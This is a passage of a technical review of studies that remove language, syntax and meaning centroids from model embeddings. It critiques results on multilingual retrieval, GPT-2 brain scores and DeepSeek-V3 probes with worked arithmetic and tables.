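In *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) removed directions instead of subtracting an average. Their method, Language Information Removal (LIR), takes 10,000 sentence vectors from a language and finds the directions that account for most of their squared length. LIR does not centre the vectors beforehand, so when the language centroid is long, the first direction will lie close to it. Removing that direction is then almost the same as projecting off the centroid.

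Yang and colleagues tested LIR on questions that each had a correct answer in 11 languages. The score, out of 100, is higher when a model ranks all 11 answers near the top. For a model trained on questions and answers in the same language, removing one direction raised the score from 23.3 to 45.2, and removing three raised it to 45.9. For a model trained to match questions with answers in other languages, removing one direction lowered the score from 62.6 to 59.5, and removing four lowered it to 56.5. The researchers suspect that the second model's main directions also contain meaning.

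*SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared centring and LIR with its own method on recent search models. The method leaves English queries unchanged and subtracts the difference between a language's centroid and the English centroid from each document in that language. The table gives the average ranking score over four benchmarks, where 1 is perfect. LIR removed only one direction per language, so the comparison does not show whether removing several would work better.

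| Search model | No correction | Centring | LIR | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embeddinggemma-300m | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.633 | 0.721 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
| bge-m3 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.711 | 0.717 |

Centring helped most where the bias was worst and hurt bge-m3, whose languages were already well aligned. Jang and colleagues suggest that removing such components can also remove meaning, but simple algebra points to another cause. Write d for a document's vector, m for its language's centroid and e for the English centroid. SHIFT at full strength turns the document into

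d − (m − e) = (d − m) + e

After SHIFT, each document equals its centred version plus the English centroid, and so does each English query, which SHIFT leaves unchanged. The two methods therefore differ only in whether all the vectors keep the English centroid, which affects cosines but contains no information about any particular document. SHIFT removes the same differences between languages as centring and loses nothing on bge-m3, so that model's loss under centring must come from changing where zero is.

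For multilingual-e5-large, Jang and colleagues used SHIFT at 60% strength, which they chose using the same four benchmarks. Centring had no adjustable strength, so part of SHIFT's lead on that model may come from tuning.

All three methods need to know which language a text is in. With multilingual-e5-large and queries in several languages, SHIFT raised the average score from 0.499 to 0.613 using the true language labels and to 0.600 using labels from an automatic detector.

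Sun and Moens (2026), in *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion*, averaged corrections across languages, whereas the other studies averaged sentence vectors. For each language, they fitted a matrix that maps a sentence's last hidden state to that of its English translation. They averaged the changes these matrices make, discarded the languages furthest from the average, and averaged the rest to get their centroid. They then applied it to every language while the model was running.

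Using one correction for all languages beat using a separate one for each language on all eight benchmarks. Averaged across four model families, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. The largest was on a test of cause and effect, where accuracy rose from 54.0% to 57.4%. Translating the questions into English first gave a higher accuracy of 59.4%.

### What else does a language centroid contain?

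A language centroid includes anything typical of the sentences averaged to make it. Libovický and colleagues computed their centroids from Wikipedia, which covers different topics in different languages, so the centroids probably include some of those differences in topic. They would also all include an encyclopaedic style.

Sentence length can also affect a language's average, because a hidden state depends partly on its position and longer sentences add more late positions. The 20-character minimum doesn't equalise length, since 20 characters is only a few words in English but can be a whole sentence in Chinese.

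These differences may matter little in practice. Yang and colleagues replaced their Wikipedia sentences with ones from Tatoeba, a collection of translated example sentences, and saw minimal changes in performance. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) compared centroids from about 480 translated questions with centroids from about 7,000 unrelated questions per language, in English, Thai and Chinese. The unrelated questions worked at least as well for shifting vectors between languages. However, both sets consisted of questions, and the much larger size of the unrelated set may have offset the mismatch in topics.

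Parallel text controls for topic and genre because it has the same content in every language. Pires and colleagues used parallel text, and Jang and colleagues used 533,000 passages of it. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) also averages over parallel text, then subtracts a content vector common to all the languages.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the first, middle and last layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to their own language's centroid. Transcripts of TED talks gave similar results. Differences in topic can't explain this, because the sentences behind all three centroids have the same content.

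Martins and Dunn conclude that language organises the vectors more than content does at every layer. Their test supports a weaker claim, that a vector's language can be identified at every layer. Because the three centroids have the same average content, even a small but consistent language component could determine which centroid is nearest to a vector.

Parallel texts can still differ in more than language. Jang and colleagues used English originals and machine translations into the other languages, so the differences they found between languages also include the difference between original and machine-translated text. Translations can also differ in length, especially when measured in tokens.

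Writing systems are harder to control for. Averaging ordinary Thai sentences can't separate the language from its script, because every sentence contains both. Martins and Dunn trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages and scored it from 0 to 1. It scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer on Thai, the only language in the data written in the Thai script. It scored only 0.74 to 0.77 on Hindi, because it confused Hindi with other languages written in the same script.

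## What did averaging over sentences with the same syntax show in GPT-2 and in brain recordings?

Averaging over sentences with the same syntax is harder than averaging over sentences in the same language, because few natural sentences share their entire structure. Caucheteux and colleagues so generated their own sentences. They took transcripts of stories that people had heard in a brain scanner and produced ten substitutes for each stretch of text, with the same syntax but random words. Each substitute had to match the original's parts of speech and, as far as possible, its dependency tree, which links every word to the word it grammatically depends on.

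Caucheteux and colleagues give "dimly so true", "wildly right good" and "then just red" as examples of phrases with the same syntax as "not very happy". Brain activity changes as a story unfolds, so they kept one vector per word instead of combining each sentence's vectors into one. The syntax centroid for "happy" is therefore the average of the activations of "true", "good", "red" and seven other adjectives, each in its own phrase.

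They focused on layer 9 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Layers at about this depth predict brain activity best, which is why a follow-up study, *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023), used layer 8.

### What probes could read from the centroid

Caucheteux and colleagues trained probes on about 2,800 words to recover five properties of each word. Two were grammatical, namely part of speech and depth in the dependency tree. The other three were frequency, semantic category and word embedding, a fixed vector that reflects the contexts in which a word usually appears. The probes recovered all five from GPT-2's original activations, but only the two grammatical ones from the centroid.

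The probes' success with part of speech and tree depth shows that averaging preserves this information. Their failure with the other three is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment's design nearly guarantees it. The centroid for "happy" comes from phrases of randomly chosen words, none of which is "happy", so their activations cannot indicate that the original word was "happy" rather than some other adjective. The probes would have failed even if GPT-2 mixed grammar and meaning inseparably.

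The failure doesn't show that the centroid contains no meaning, either. The test checked only for the original word, so a probe for the meanings of "true" or "red" might still find traces of both.

A centroid that predicts part of speech should also predict word frequency better than chance, because words like "the" and "of" are far more common than most nouns. If it does not, the test either compared words of similar grammatical type or was not very sensitive.

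In *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023) trained models on text in which grammatical labels replaced every word. A classifier could still identify a word's semantic category from these models' vectors about 25% of the time, compared with 16% by chance.

### The brain test

The recordings came from 345 people who listened to stories during fMRI. The stories last about 4.6 hours in total, though each person heard only some of them. For each voxel, Caucheteux and colleagues fitted a linear map from GPT-2's activations to the person's brain activity, then used it to predict activity in a held-out part of the recordings. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is called the brain score.

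The syntactic score is the brain score of the centroids, and the semantic score is the brain score of the original activations minus the syntactic score. Both were above zero across largely the same network, which includes frontal, temporal and parietal regions in both hemispheres. Caucheteux and colleagues concluded that syntax and semantics share a distributed network of brain regions instead of occupying separate modules.

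The results appear mainly as brain maps, with few individual scores. The maps' colour scales go up to a correlation of 0.25 for the full activations and 0.1 for the components. In the 2023 study, which used 304 of the same 345 people, the highest score for the full activations was 0.23, about 60% of the maximum possible given the noise in the recordings.

Other methods have also found syntax spread widely in the brain. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes work by Zhang and colleagues that separated syntactic features from BERT's activations. They found that parts of speech and dependencies matched activity across brain networks rather than in one local region.

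The overlap between the maps is good evidence that neither component is confined to one small area. It is much weaker evidence that the two components matter equally in each area, because with 345 people even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Comparing the sizes of the two scores can't show whether they do, because correlations do not add.

Suppose syntax and meaning are uncorrelated, and each alone predicts a voxel's activity with a correlation of 0.20. Together they predict it with a correlation of √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.28. The syntactic score is then 0.20 and the semantic score only 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, although the two contribute equally. Any information the centroid shares with meaning also counts as syntax.

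The centroid may also predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with grammar. In the 2023 study, the scanner took one image every 1.5 seconds, during which a listener hears about four words, and Caucheteux and colleagues added up the activations of those words. These vectors share a large global mean, so their sum grows with the number of words, whatever the words are. The substitutes have as many words as the original, so their centroids would also track how fast the narrator is speaking. Speech rate alone predicts brain activity, and it does so best in the language network.

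Pasquiou and colleagues guarded against this by measuring how much their models added to a baseline of sound energy, word onsets and word frequency. They warn that intonation and rhythm could still contribute, because determiners and pronouns are usually short and unstressed and people tend to pause at the end of a sentence.

### Everything else counts as semantics

Caucheteux and colleagues define semantics as whatever the syntax centroid leaves out, though they qualify this definition. The remainder contains meaning, but also several other things.

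One is sampling noise. If the individual part of each activation has four times the squared length of the shared part, as in the earlier illustration, noise makes up 29% of the squared length of a ten-phrase centroid. If the regression can't filter out this noise, a syntactic score of 0.20 falls to about 0.17. The semantic score is calculated by subtracting the syntactic score, so it rises by the same amount. Noise therefore inflates the semantic score, while the arithmetic of correlations favours the syntactic score, and the published maps do not show which effect is larger.

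The 2023 study subtracted the centroid from each activation and used the resulting vector as the semantic component. By the earlier formula, about 9% of this vector's squared length is noise from the ten substitutes.

Predictability also ends up in the remainder. A word in a real story often follows naturally from what came before, while "red" is unexpected after "then just". GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word, so its activations probably reflect this difference, and brain activity is known to vary with how expected a word is. The storyteller's style ends up in the remainder too, because random words have no consistent style.

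The centroid mostly retains the effect of a word's position, because the word and its substitutes occupy the same place in their phrases. The method therefore counts this effect as syntax. Rare words are an exception because GPT-2 splits them into several tokens, which shifts the positions of later words by different amounts in different sentences.

Subtracting the syntax centroid leaves some effects of grammar in the remainder, perhaps most importantly those that depend on how syntax combines with particular words. "The boy kissed the girl" and "The girl kissed the boy" have the same words and the same syntax centroid, so everything that distinguishes them is in the remainder. Calling that difference semantic is defensible because the sentences differ in meaning, but they differ only because syntax assigns each noun its role. A brain region that specialises in working out who did what would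 therefore appear on the map as semantic.

Caucheteux and colleagues computed a narrower score that comes closer to isolating the roles words play in a sentence. They joined the syntax centroid to GPT-2's vectors for the individual words, taken before any context enters, and measured how much better the full layer-9 activations predicted brain activity than this combination did. Grammar and word meanings can't produce a gain on this score unless they interact. However, besides roles, the gain can include the sense that an ambiguous word takes on in context, predictability, and any syntax obscured by noise in the centroid.

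### Splitting syntax from meaning in other ways

In the 2023 study, Caucheteux and colleagues used the method to test how far ahead the brain predicts. They added the activations of seven upcoming words to those of the current word and measured the gain in brain score. The gain for the semantic component was largest when the window ended eight words ahead, and it was spread over a network that peaked in the frontal and parietal lobes. The gain for the syntactic component was largest at five words ahead and was confined to superior temporal and left frontal areas.

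Syntax looked more localised in this study than in 2021, but this study tested only prediction, not everything the brain represents. The three-word difference is about 1.2 seconds of speech, less than the time between two brain images, so its credibility depends on averaging over many people.

The centroids in this study also retained some meaning. At each point in a story, the ten substitutes continued the same real text. For example, "Great, your paper" was followed by "remains so true" or "appears so small". GPT-2's activations for each continuation depend on "paper", so their average does too. This probably had a limited effect on the results, because the current word's activations already contain much of that context and the score measures only what the upcoming words add.

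Pasquiou and colleagues separated semantic and syntactic information before training instead of afterwards. They trained one GPT-2 model only on the content words of a collection of novels and another only on grammatical labels, such as part of speech and number. They did the same with GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector. They used the models to predict the brain activity of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*.

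Both kinds of model predicted activity in a wide network across both hemispheres, much as in 2021, but the voxels that each predicted best were often different. Pasquiou and colleagues took the top 10% of voxels for syntax and the top 10% for semantics, and measured their overlap as the number of voxels in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.05. In the left hemisphere, the overlap was 0.14 with GloVe and 0.20 with GPT-2, compared with 0.52 with GloVe and 0.60 with GPT-2 in the right.

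They also measured what syntax and semantics each added to the other, whereas the 2021 study had measured only what the full activations added to syntax. Semantics still made a unique contribution throughout the network, but the unique contribution of syntax shrank to a few areas, mainly in the superior and anterior temporal lobes, the left inferior frontal gyrus and a region involved in planning movement. Much of the wide syntactic network found in 2021 may therefore reflect information that syntax and semantics share.

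A GPT-2 model trained on the full text predicted activity in most of the network better than the two restricted models combined. GloVe, which ignores context, showed no such gain. This fits the idea that grammar and meaning interact in ways that a sum can't capture. Pasquiou and colleagues say the gain could also have arisen because deleting words like "and" and "or" damaged the meaning of the sentences given to the semantic model.

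### Words or sentence structure?

How well GPT-2's activations predict brain responses may depend mostly on which words a sentence contains. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, using brain recordings from ten people who read 627 sentences. They fitted a linear map from GPT-2 XL's activations for some of the original sentences to the brain responses. They then gave the model altered versions of the other sentences and checked how well the map still predicted the brain responses to the unaltered versions.

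| What GPT-2 XL received | Brain score |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| All words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| Random words, same length | 0.03 |
| A random other sentence | 0.01 |

Reversing the word order lowered the score by only about a quarter, while deleting the content words removed most of it. The pattern was much the same when Kauf and colleagues also fitted the map to altered sentences, so it doesn't arise merely because the map hadn't been fitted to scrambled text.

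These results are hard to compare directly with the syntactic scores of 2021. None of the 16 alterations kept a sentence's grammar while replacing all its words, as a syntax centroid does. Kauf and colleagues also predicted only one response per sentence, usually from the activation of the final full stop. Much of what a syntax centroid tracks in a story, such as the alternation of nouns, verbs and function words, happens within sentences, so such a test would not show it.

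The brain may still use structure despite the high score for reversed sentences, because a reader who sees "pollen produce that plants" can still guess that the plants produce the pollen. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) argues that word-level information does not explain the whole match between models and brains.

Sentences that use the same words in different roles give a sharper test. In one fMRI experiment, 30 people read 108 sentences in six sets, each with its own small vocabulary. In some pairs of sentences, two nouns, such as "director" and "cameraman", swapped roles. The experimenters checked whether sentences with similar vectors also produced similar brain activity.

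Across all pairs of sentences, transformer models such as those derived from BERT matched responses in the language network no better than an average of fixed word vectors. Within sets of sentences that used nearly the same words, the average of word vectors had a correlation of −0.20 with the brain data, and the transformers had one of −0.05. A model that labelled each word's role before comparing sentences reached 0.07. The brain's response thus depended on who did what, which the transformers' vectors reflected poorly. If GPT-2 has the same weakness, comparisons based on its activations could largely miss a brain region that responds to these roles, however researchers divide the activations into syntax and semantics.

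## What happened when syntax and meaning centroids were removed from DeepSeek-V3?

Acevedo and colleagues built separate centroids for syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, removed each in turn, and measured the effect on both properties. Their abstract describes this as "subtracting" the centroids, but their main experiments use projection removal. The brain study, by contrast, built a centroid only for syntax and counted everything else as semantics.

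### How they made the sentences

The grammar experiments use part-of-speech (POS) templates, which are sequences of word classes. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" follows the template pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun. Acevedo and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 250 templates of six to ten words, then for up to 100 sentences that fit each template. The sentences all had to be statements without proper nouns.

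Gemini usually produced far fewer than 100 sentences per template. The researchers checked the output by hand and dropped templates that had fewer than five sentences or kept producing odd ones, which left the 2,098 sentences in 96 templates. They then had language models write several partners for each sentence.

| Partner | What it shares with the original | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax twin | POS template | Meaning and most words (average word overlap 0.1) |
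| English paraphrase | Meaning | Sentence structure (word overlap below 0.65) |
| Six translations | Meaning | Language |

The syntax centroid removed from the originals was built from the twins, and vice versa. The semantic centroid was built only from the six translations. If it had included the English original or its paraphrase, removing it would have removed English wording as well as meaning, and shared wording may be part of what makes a paraphrase similar to the original.

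A POS template is a rough description of syntax. "She ate the soup with a spoon" and "She ate the soup with a garnish" have the same template, but "with a spoon" describes the eating and "with a garnish" describes the soup. Caucheteux and colleagues tried to match such dependencies as well as parts of speech. Beyond word class, the tags that Acevedo and colleagues used also distinguish past from present tense and singular from plural, so some of what their method counts as syntax is also part of a sentence's meaning.

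Models can also learn spurious associations between a template and a subject area. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) studies these associations by keeping a template fixed and replacing its words with synonyms, antonyms, or words that make the sentence nonsense. If DeepSeek-V3 has learned such associations, its syntax centroids could contain some topic information even when the averaged sentences have unrelated meanings.

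### Similarity between syntax twins

The researchers measured similarity with the neighbour-rank score, which adapts an idea from *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021). They first clipped the most extreme activation values, because a few very large entries can dominate the distances.

Originals and twins had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3 with the last six tokens concatenated, and above 0.4 with tokens averaged. The scores were already high in the first layers and stayed roughly constant. This similarity probably requires little processing, because words of the same class tend to have similar vectors from the start, and concatenation lines them up position by position.

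Removing the matching syntax centroid lowered similarity considerably, though not to zero. Removing the centroid of a random other template lowered it less.

To interpret these scores, it helps to know what they reward when about 22 sentences share each template. Suppose the vectors identified each sentence's template perfectly and contained nothing else. An original's nearest neighbour would be a random sentence with the same template. Among the twins, its counterpart would be one of the 21 nearest, with an average rank of 11. The score would be

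1 − 2 × 11 / 2,098 = 0.99

Knowing the template is therefore enough for a nearly perfect score, but much coarser information also gives a high score. If the vectors only sorted N sentences into M equal groups, the average rank would be about N/(2M) and the score about 1 − 1/M.

| Equal groups that the vectors distinguish | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 96 | 0.99 |

So a score of 0.7 requires fewer than four groups. Sentences in this dataset have five possible lengths, and twins always have the same length, so length alone could produce a score of up to 0.8 if the five lengths were equally common and dominated the distances. A similarity above 0.7 shows that twins share some prominent property, which may be much simpler than the whole template.

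The grammar probe is a finer test because it must identify the exact template. It was right for 85% of the original sentences, using only the last three tokens of each. Either attention had carried information about the earlier words to those tokens, or the sentence endings alone are almost enough to identify the template. A classifier given only the tags of the last three words would show how much the endings reveal.

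### Similarity between paraphrases

Paraphrase similarity, by contrast, was very low in the early layers, peaked in the middle of the network, and fell again at the last layer, whose output is used to predict the next word. Averaging activations across tokens gave the strongest signal.

Acevedo and colleagues had found the same rise and fall in their 2025 study of translations, which used longer and more natural text. They used sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels, with 1,000 to 3,000 translated pairs for each of six languages: Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch and Hungarian. They excluded the last two tokens of each sentence, which were always punctuation and would have made unrelated sentences look alike. For all six languages, English sentences and their translations agreed most in the central layers, although the agreement was weaker for Hungarian.

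In the layers where English and Italian neighbourhoods agreed most, each predicted the other equally well. In later layers, the English sentences predicted their translations better than the translations predicted them. The researchers take the symmetry in the middle layers as a sign that meaning there is largely independent of language.

They also compared DeepSeek-V3's vectors for image captions with the vectors that a separate vision model, DinoV2, produced for the images. They took the caption vectors from about 60% of the way through DeepSeek-V3, within the range of layers where translations agreed most. For each caption, they found the nearest other caption. On average, that caption's image ranked about 5% of the way down a list of images ordered by closeness to the first caption's image. Captions and images have no words in common, so this agreement can't come from shared wording.

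Neighbourhood overlap, a stricter measure, gave lower numbers. It is the share of an item's closest neighbours that are the same in both sets. For English and Italian, it peaked at about 0.4 with averaged tokens, 0.2 with concatenated tokens and 0.1 with the last token alone. Acevedo and colleagues note that it treats a neighbour just outside the cutoff as a complete miss. That criticism is fair, but the low values also suggest that broad similarities between sentences carry over between the two languages better than closest neighbours do.

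Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that existing similarity measures also inflate the scores of deeper or wider networks. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores of randomly permuted data, much of the apparent agreement between models disappeared, but agreement on local neighbourhoods remained. Size alone can't explain DeepSeek-V3's scores, because shuffled pairs scored about 0.

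Removing the semantic centroid strongly reduced paraphrase similarity, most clearly in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues also varied the number of translations in the centroid from one to six. They found no significant change between four and six, and conclude that more languages would probably not strengthen the effect. Adding translations would also not remove errors that all of them share.

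Some languages may also contribute more noise than others. In the 2025 study, the researchers compared English with 12 languages in a smaller model, Qwen3-8b, and found better agreement for languages with more content on the web. The correlation between web content and the measure of disagreement was −0.86 when Chinese was excluded, but −0.56 and no longer statistically significant when it was included. The researchers suspect their source badly underestimates the amount of Chinese text online.

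Some of the similarity that remains after the removal may come from shared words rather than meaning. A paraphrase can share more than half of its words with the original, and a centroid of translations into other languages can't remove most of the effect of those English words. But shared words can't be the main source of similarity, because the English sentences were slightly more similar to their translations than to their paraphrases. The instructions may explain this difference, since the language models were told to paraphrase loosely and change the structure, while most of the translations were supposed to be plain and faithful.

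### The drop from mismatched centroids

The size of the drop from mismatched centroids in the middle layers remains unexplained.

One possible explanation is that the centroids still contained a global mean, and the probe results support this. In the probe experiments, the researchers did subtract the global mean, and removing mismatched centroids had little effect. Template accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.81 with a mismatched syntax centroid, and paraphrase recall fell from 0.85 to 0.83 with a mismatched semantic centroid.

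The support is indirect, because the probes and the similarity score differ in other ways too.

### Removing one property and measuring the other

Acevedo and colleagues tested whether removing one kind of centroid affected the other kind of similarity. Removing semantic centroids from the originals and their syntax twins barely changed syntax similarity, and removing randomly chosen semantic centroids had about the same effect. Removing syntax centroids from the originals significantly reduced their similarity to the paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, though it remained well above zero. Removing random syntax centroids reduced it less.

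The paper concludes that syntax can be separated from meaning more easily than meaning from syntax. Its explanation is that two sentences with the same grammatical structure still share it after their meaning is removed, but removing syntax may also remove information that meaning depends on, such as which noun comes before the verb. The paper tentatively connects this to the view in linguistics that syntax is an autonomous module of language.

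Their own probes give different results. In the table, paraphrase recall is the share of sentences whose paraphrase ranks in the top three. The table also includes two smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen2-7b and Google's Gemma3-12b. Each number comes from whichever layer gave the best result.

| Removed from the sentence | Template accuracy: DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b | Paraphrase recall: DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
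|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Matching syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Mismatched syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Matching semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Mismatched semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

After the syntax centroids were removed from DeepSeek-V3, the classifier could barely identify the template, but paraphrase recall rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Removing the meaning centroids lowered paraphrase recall and left template accuracy unchanged. On these probes, neither removal harms the other property, so the asymmetry between the two removals disappears.

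The researchers ran each probe only once and gave no estimate of the variance, but the rise in DeepSeek-V3's recall is unlikely to be chance. With roughly 1,600 sentences, a recall of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.01, so a gain of 0.05 is about five standard errors. Recall also rose by 0.09 in Gemma3-12b, but by only 0.01 in Qwen2-7b. Mismatched syntax centroids produced no gain in any of the three models.

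The two scores can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the vectors for 2,000 sentences and their paraphrases recorded only which of four equally common topics each belonged to. The neighbour-rank score would be 0.75, but the correct paraphrase would be among the top three only 0.6% of the time, because 500 paraphrases would be equally close. If instead each sentence's vector shared a direction with that of its own paraphrase and was unrelated to those of all other sentences, top-three recall would be perfect and the neighbour-rank score would be about 0.

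Syntax centroids may therefore contain broad properties that a sentence shares with many others. The template of "We must carefully observe the rules" includes a modal verb, and a good paraphrase will also express an obligation. Sentences about obligations could then be neighbours among both the originals and the paraphrases. Removing the syntax centroid would weaken this grouping and lower the neighbour-rank score. It would do little harm to recall, which depends on details such as observing and rules. Recall could even improve, because the cosine would no longer reflect the original's structure, which the paraphrase was written to avoid.

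The way ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases could have a similar effect. If it tended to rewrite sentences that share a template in the same way, those sentences would be neighbours in both sets because of their structure, even if their meanings differed. Shuffling the paraphrases among sentences with the same template would test for this. If the score stayed well above zero, part of the paraphrase similarity would come from the template. The published control shuffles the whole dataset, which removes similarity due to templates along with similarity due to meaning.

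Paraphrase similarity is low in the early layers, where syntax similarity is already high, so the two sets can't share much surface structure. They could still share a more abstract pattern that the model computes only later, such as tense or modality.

The two cross-tests also used different kinds of vector. The researchers tested syntax similarity with concatenated tokens and paraphrase similarity with averaged ones, because those methods gave the stronger signals. But semantic centroids make up a smaller part of concatenated vectors, so removing them may have left syntax similarity largely intact partly because there was little to remove. Running both cross-tests with both kinds of vector would make the comparison fairer.

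The removals were also incomplete. Removing each twin's component along the original's semantic centroid left the twin's own meaning almost intact, because that centroid is unrelated to it. In the other test, the paraphrases kept their syntax.

The probe results could hide an asymmetry in particular layers, because the table gives recall only at the best layer for each condition. Removing syntax reduced paraphrase similarity most in the middle layers, and recall might also have varied by layer, falling at some and rising at others. The evidence so far supports partial separation of syntax and meaning, but the claim that syntax is more independent depends on the neighbour-rank score.

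### How far the results generalise

Most of the similarity results also held in the two smaller models. Their syntax curves closely matched DeepSeek-V3's, and the cross-tests came out the same way. Paraphrase similarity varied more. In Gemma3-12b, it peaked much earlier in the network and then fell to its lowest point, a dip absent from the other two models. Gemma3-12b also had by far the lowest paraphrase recall, at 0.55.

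All three models received the same sentences, so their agreement is evidence that the findings don't depend on one network, but it can't reveal problems with the dataset. Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences were written by language models, which may have passed on their biases, and that none is longer than ten words. They studied syntax only in English. They also caution that they used only two probes and haven't established how the results depend on model size, training data or training objective.

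### How much of a sentence vector the centroids explain

A centroid can strongly affect a similarity score or a probe even if it makes up a small part of the vector. Acevedo and colleagues therefore measured how much of each sentence vector's squared length lies along its two centroids. For a sentence x and its centroid c, with the global mean subtracted from both, the share is the squared cosine:

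(x·c)² / (|x|² |c|²)

The syntax and semantic centroids were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.1. The researchers removed the small overlap from the syntax centroid to avoid counting it twice.

Together, the two centroids accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length in the central layers. Syntax had the larger share in the first layers and meaning in the central ones. As with the similarity scores, results were higher for syntax with concatenation and for meaning with averaging.

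The remaining 60% may contain information about particular words. Acevedo and colleagues think it more plausible that their centroids capture only part of a sentence's syntax and meaning. They suggest that methods more complex than averaging, including non-linear ones, might capture more.

Sampling noise also lowers the measured share. Suppose that a fraction a of a sentence's squared length is truly common to its group, and that the centroid averages k other sentences with independent individual parts. The measured share is then about

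a² / (a + (1 − a)/k)

If the true share of meaning were 40%, a centroid of six translations would show only 32%. If the true share of syntax were 10%, a centroid of 22 sentences would show 7% and a centroid of five would show 4%. The figure of 40% could therefore underestimate what the sentences in each group have in common. It could still overestimate syntax and meaning themselves, because it includes anything else the sentences share.

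The share of the vector that a component takes up is also a poor guide to how much the component matters. In the central layers, syntax takes up less of the vector than meaning does, but removing the syntax centroid reduced template accuracy to 0.10 or less at every layer, while removing the semantic centroid left paraphrase recall at 0.66. The tasks differ, however, because a template's centroid represents exactly the category that the classifier has to recognise, while a paraphrase can also be found by its words. The fall in template accuracy also doesn't establish whether the vectors still contain the template.

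### When the two components appear during training

The developers of Pythia-6.9b released checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000 of its training, and Acevedo and colleagues computed the centroids' shares at a series of them. The share of syntax peaked much earlier than the share of meaning. It had risen greatly by step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, and was spread across the layers differently than at the end. The share of meaning grew gradually in the central layers later in training.

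The researchers say this order fits the asymmetry in the cross-tests, since syntax that develops first could be independent of meaning, while meaning might build on syntax. But learning syntax first doesn't make it independent of meaning in the finished model.

The semantic share may also have grown late for a simpler reason: Pythia, trained mostly on English, could have represented the meaning of English sentences well before it learned to match them with Arabic or Turkish ones. Pythia doesn't officially support the six languages used for the semantic centroids. The researchers conjecture that its training data contained enough text in them, because its final results resemble those of the other models. Measuring similarity between English paraphrases at each checkpoint would help to separate the two explanations.

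### A learned alternative to centroids

A later study supports the partial separation of syntax and meaning without using averages. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained a linear transformation to split sentence vectors into three blocks, for syntax, meaning and everything else. Training made the meaning blocks similar across paraphrases and the syntax blocks similar across sentences with the same template. The study used GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models.

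The transformation was trained on one collection of sentences and tested on another. In the meaning test, each block was used to find a sentence's one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same template as the original. In the syntax test, each block was used to find the one sentence with the same template as the original among 70 paraphrases.

In one model, the semantic block's accuracy on the syntax task was 94% lower than the syntactic block's. On the meaning task, the syntactic block's accuracy was 66% lower than the semantic block's. These gaps shrank to 33% and 16% when Saha and colleagues built the blocks from whole neurons rather than mixtures of neurons. Syntax and meaning therefore occupy largely different directions in the vectors, even though many neurons carry both. The separation held at all depths of the network.

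The two studies support each other because their methods have different weaknesses. A centroid is a single direction that needs no training but may be noisy. A learned block has many directions and can capture more of a property, but training might also pick up any other regularity that separates the example pairs. Saha and colleagues tested what each block could retrieve in language models, but not what the rest of the vector could still do without it, so their result does not directly replicate the cross-tests.

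Saha and colleagues' syntactic block still found a fair number of paraphrases, which seems similar to the asymmetry in DeepSeek-V3, where removing syntax reduced paraphrase similarity. But they note that their paraphrases often share many tokens with the originals, and a block could use those tokens to find a paraphrase without representing its meaning. The paraphrases used with DeepSeek-V3 have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Paraphrases that share no content words with the originals would better test whether syntax and meaning overlap.

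## If similarity or probe accuracy falls, has the information been removed?

Removing syntax centroids from DeepSeek-V3's activations made the vectors for sentences with the same template less similar, and a probe could then barely identify the template. Both results can occur even when the vectors still contain information about the template.

A fall in similarity is weaker evidence of removal than a fall in probe accuracy, because distances mostly reflect the parts of a vector that vary most. Suppose the vectors of statements and questions always differ by 2 in one entry, while thousands of other entries vary much more from sentence to sentence. Two statements would hardly be closer to each other than to a question, but a classifier using only that one entry would always tell statements from questions.

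A failed probe is stronger evidence of removal than a fall in similarity. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of probe and on whether researchers trained the probe on the altered vectors. An exact result exists for linear probes.

### What equal averages rule out

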